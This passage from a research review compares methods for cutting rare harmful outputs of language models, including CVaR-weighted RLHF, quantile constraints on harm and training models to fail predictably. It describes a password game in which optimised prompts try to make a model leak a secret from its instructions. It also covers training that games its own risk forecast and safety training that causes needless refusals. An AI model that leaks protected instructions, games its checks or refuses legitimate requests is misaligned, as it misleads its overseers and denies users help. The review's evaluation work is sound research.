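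Training on the worst 10% gave much better results in the lower tail. It reduced the broader average only for film reviews, where the gap (0.10) is smaller than the spread between runs (about 0.25). The adjustable model did about as well as the better fixed model in each row. A separate language model acting as judge gave broadly similar rankings, so the gains probably don't come only from errors in the reward models. The harmlessness score does not measure whether an answer is useful, and a refusal can score well. Liu and colleagues give no rule for choosing α in a real product.

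### Constraining the whole distribution of harm

*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) also measured helpfulness. It starts from Safe RLHF, which trains one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm, then maximises helpfulness subject to a limit on average harm. Its alternative, RAD, compares the harm scores of the new model and a reference model quantile by quantile, and requires the weighted sum of the reductions to reach a chosen amount. The weights can be equal across quantiles or placed only on the highest ones, which corresponds to CVaR.

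The requirement counts only reductions in harm. Suppose the required reduction is 10 and the weights are equal. A model could lower its harm score by 12 on the safest 90% of outcomes, for a total of 10.8, and meet the requirement even if its harm score rose by 50 on the worst 10%. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee depends on such increases disappearing, and report that the increases usually shrink towards zero during training.

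They trained Qwen2.5 3B with several weightings. The harm model used in training classified 55% of responses as safe after supervised fine-tuning, 93% after Safe RLHF and 97% with CVaR weights. The CVaR version was less harmful than Safe RLHF in the upper tail of harm but more harmful on average, and it was less helpful. A gentler weighting, which rises exponentially towards the highest quantiles, produced 96% safe responses and was about as helpful as Safe RLHF.

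The advantage was smaller on HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts not used in training. With GPT-4o-mini as judge, the CVaR version was less harmful than Safe RLHF on 28.6% of prompts and more harmful on 24.9%, a difference well within the variation between runs. The version with exponential weights was less harmful on 28.0% and more harmful on 19.9%. So in this experiment, a moderate emphasis on the tail looks at least as good as an extreme one, and has smaller drawbacks.

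### Few failures to learn from

All these methods need examples of failure, and a stricter definition of failure leaves fewer of them. At α = 1%, a CVaR update uses only ten answers from a batch of 1,000, so it is noisy. TailRL has the same problem with rare high scores.

A looser definition of the tail provides more examples but dilutes the rare ones. If a harmful answer occurs once in 10,000 samples, it makes up only a thousandth of the worst 10%. Even if its reward is 10 points below the rest of that group, eliminating it raises the CVaR by 0.01. Nearly all the training signal comes from answers that are mediocre or mildly bad. In the ChatGPT figures from the previous section, even the most common kind of disallowed content appeared about once in 900 responses, far below the rates in these experiments.

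Developers could deliberately add failures to training by using prompts that often cause them. The model would then learn mainly about the failures its developers know how to provoke.

Stronger constraints can also make a model less useful. The easiest way to reduce harm on a suspicious prompt is to refuse. If the harm model cannot distinguish a dangerous question about medicines from a nurse's legitimate one, training will discourage answers to both. Chittepu and colleagues measured helpfulness on prompts from a safety dataset, so their results do not show how often their models needlessly refused ordinary requests. A better test would compare the methods on harmless questions that resemble harmful ones.

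### Training for predictable failure

A developer who cannot eliminate rare failures may at least want to know how bad they will be. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) start from the straight-line forecasts of Jones and colleagues, which fail if deployment contains a rare kind of prompt that the test lacks. Schwarzer and Niekum fine-tune the model so that its highest risk scores lie closer to the line, rather than improving the forecast.

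The main experiment is a password game with Qwen3-0.6B. The model's instructions contain a secret password and forbid revealing it, and each prompt is an attempt to extract it. If p is the probability that the model's next token is the password, the prompt's risk score is −ln(−ln p), as in the original forecasting work. Only 0.32% of prompts contain text optimised to cause a leak, so a test set of 44 prompts usually has none of these, but a deployment set of 891 usually has at least one.

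During training, the researchers repeatedly split a large collection of prompts into a small test set and a large deployment set. They forecast the deployment set's highest scores from the test set and use the squared error as the training loss. A model could reduce this error by becoming riskier, for example by raising its test scores until the forecast matches the highest deployment scores. The method therefore uses a score's gradient only if following it would lower that score. In a run without this safeguard and with a fixed split, the error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of a leak rose from about 0.11 to more than 0.5.

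With the safeguard, training reduced the squared forecast error on new passwords by a factor of about 60. Direct training to reduce leaks and a statistical correction to the forecast each reduced it by a factor of less than 6. Both kinds of training lowered the highest leak probability by about 40 orders of magnitude. In a second test, an agent had to cross a grid with occasional traps. Ordinary training for higher reward improved the forecast by a factor of 15, compared with 14 for the new method, so special training is not always necessary.

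Part of the gain in the password game comes from compressing the tail. If training halves the distances between the highest scores without changing the tail's shape, the forecast error halves and the squared error falls by a factor of four. Schwarzer and Niekum estimated how much of the gain remains after rescaling the scores to roughly the original tail's spread. They also tested a version that limits both compression and other changes to the model. The table covers a harder password game and a set of real toxic prompts, where the risk is a reply that begins with an offensive word.

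| Test | Training | Error reduced by a factor of | Factor after rescaling | Fall in highest risk, orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Password game | Main method | 185 | 0.20 | 44.5 |
| Password game | Minimal change | 4.4 | 3.5 | 2.6 |
| Toxic prompts | Main method | 6.4 | 0.18 | 46 |
| Toxic prompts | Minimal change | 3.2 | 3.2 | 1.7 |

A factor below 1 means the forecast is worse than before training. By this measure, the main method's improvement came entirely from compression. Schwarzer and Niekum treat rescaling as a diagnostic because other reasonable ways to adjust for spread would give different numbers, and because a compressed tail is in fact easier to forecast. But the smaller gains from minimal-change training are better evidence that a model can learn a more predictable pattern of failure. The main method also changed the model drastically on the toxic-prompt test.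 Its KL divergence on ordinary prompts was 22 nats at the first token, compared with 0.00004 for the minimal-change version.

### Predictable or rarer?

Making failures rarer is more valuable than making them predictable, unless the forecast changes what someone does. Suppose one model's riskiest prompt causes harm once in 1,000 attempts but is forecast to do so once in 100,000. A second model's riskiest prompt causes harm once in 200 attempts, as forecast. A developer with a limit of once in 10,000 would hold back the second model but release the first because of the bad forecast, even though it also exceeds the limit. If the developer had to release one of them, the first would be the better choice, because its riskiest prompt causes harm one-fifth as often.

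The forecast also must stay reliable after training. Schwarzer and Niekum warn that training against a risk score can make it a worse measure of the real danger, and they recommend checks that were not used in training. Their method needs risk scores for large sets of training prompts, including the rare kinds. In the password game, the optimised prompts were rare in each small test set but present in the training collection. A kind of attack absent from both could still cause failures far above the line.

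### Failures that the score misses

Every method here controls only the failures that its loss or judge can detect. The chance constraint checks whether the model still assigns high probability to stored safe answers on a fixed set of prompts. The model could pass this check and still become less safe on requests unlike those prompts. Entesari and Fazlyab suggest scoring the model's own answers with a reward model instead. This would cover more behaviour, but the reward model's errors would carry over into the constraint.

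CVaR training already has that dependence. In the earlier barking dog example, training on the lowest rewards would suppress the insults but not the lethal sedative advice or the poisoning guide, however small α is, because both score higher than the insults.

The risk score in the password game covers only the first token of a reply. Before training, a 4-billion-parameter model leaked the password in 388 of 8,064 sampled replies, and 170 of those leaks came only after the first token. After either forecast training or direct training against leaks, the model leaked no passwords in the same test. Leaks were easy to detect because the password is an exact string. Harmful advice has no fixed wording, so a similar check would need another judge, which would make its own errors.
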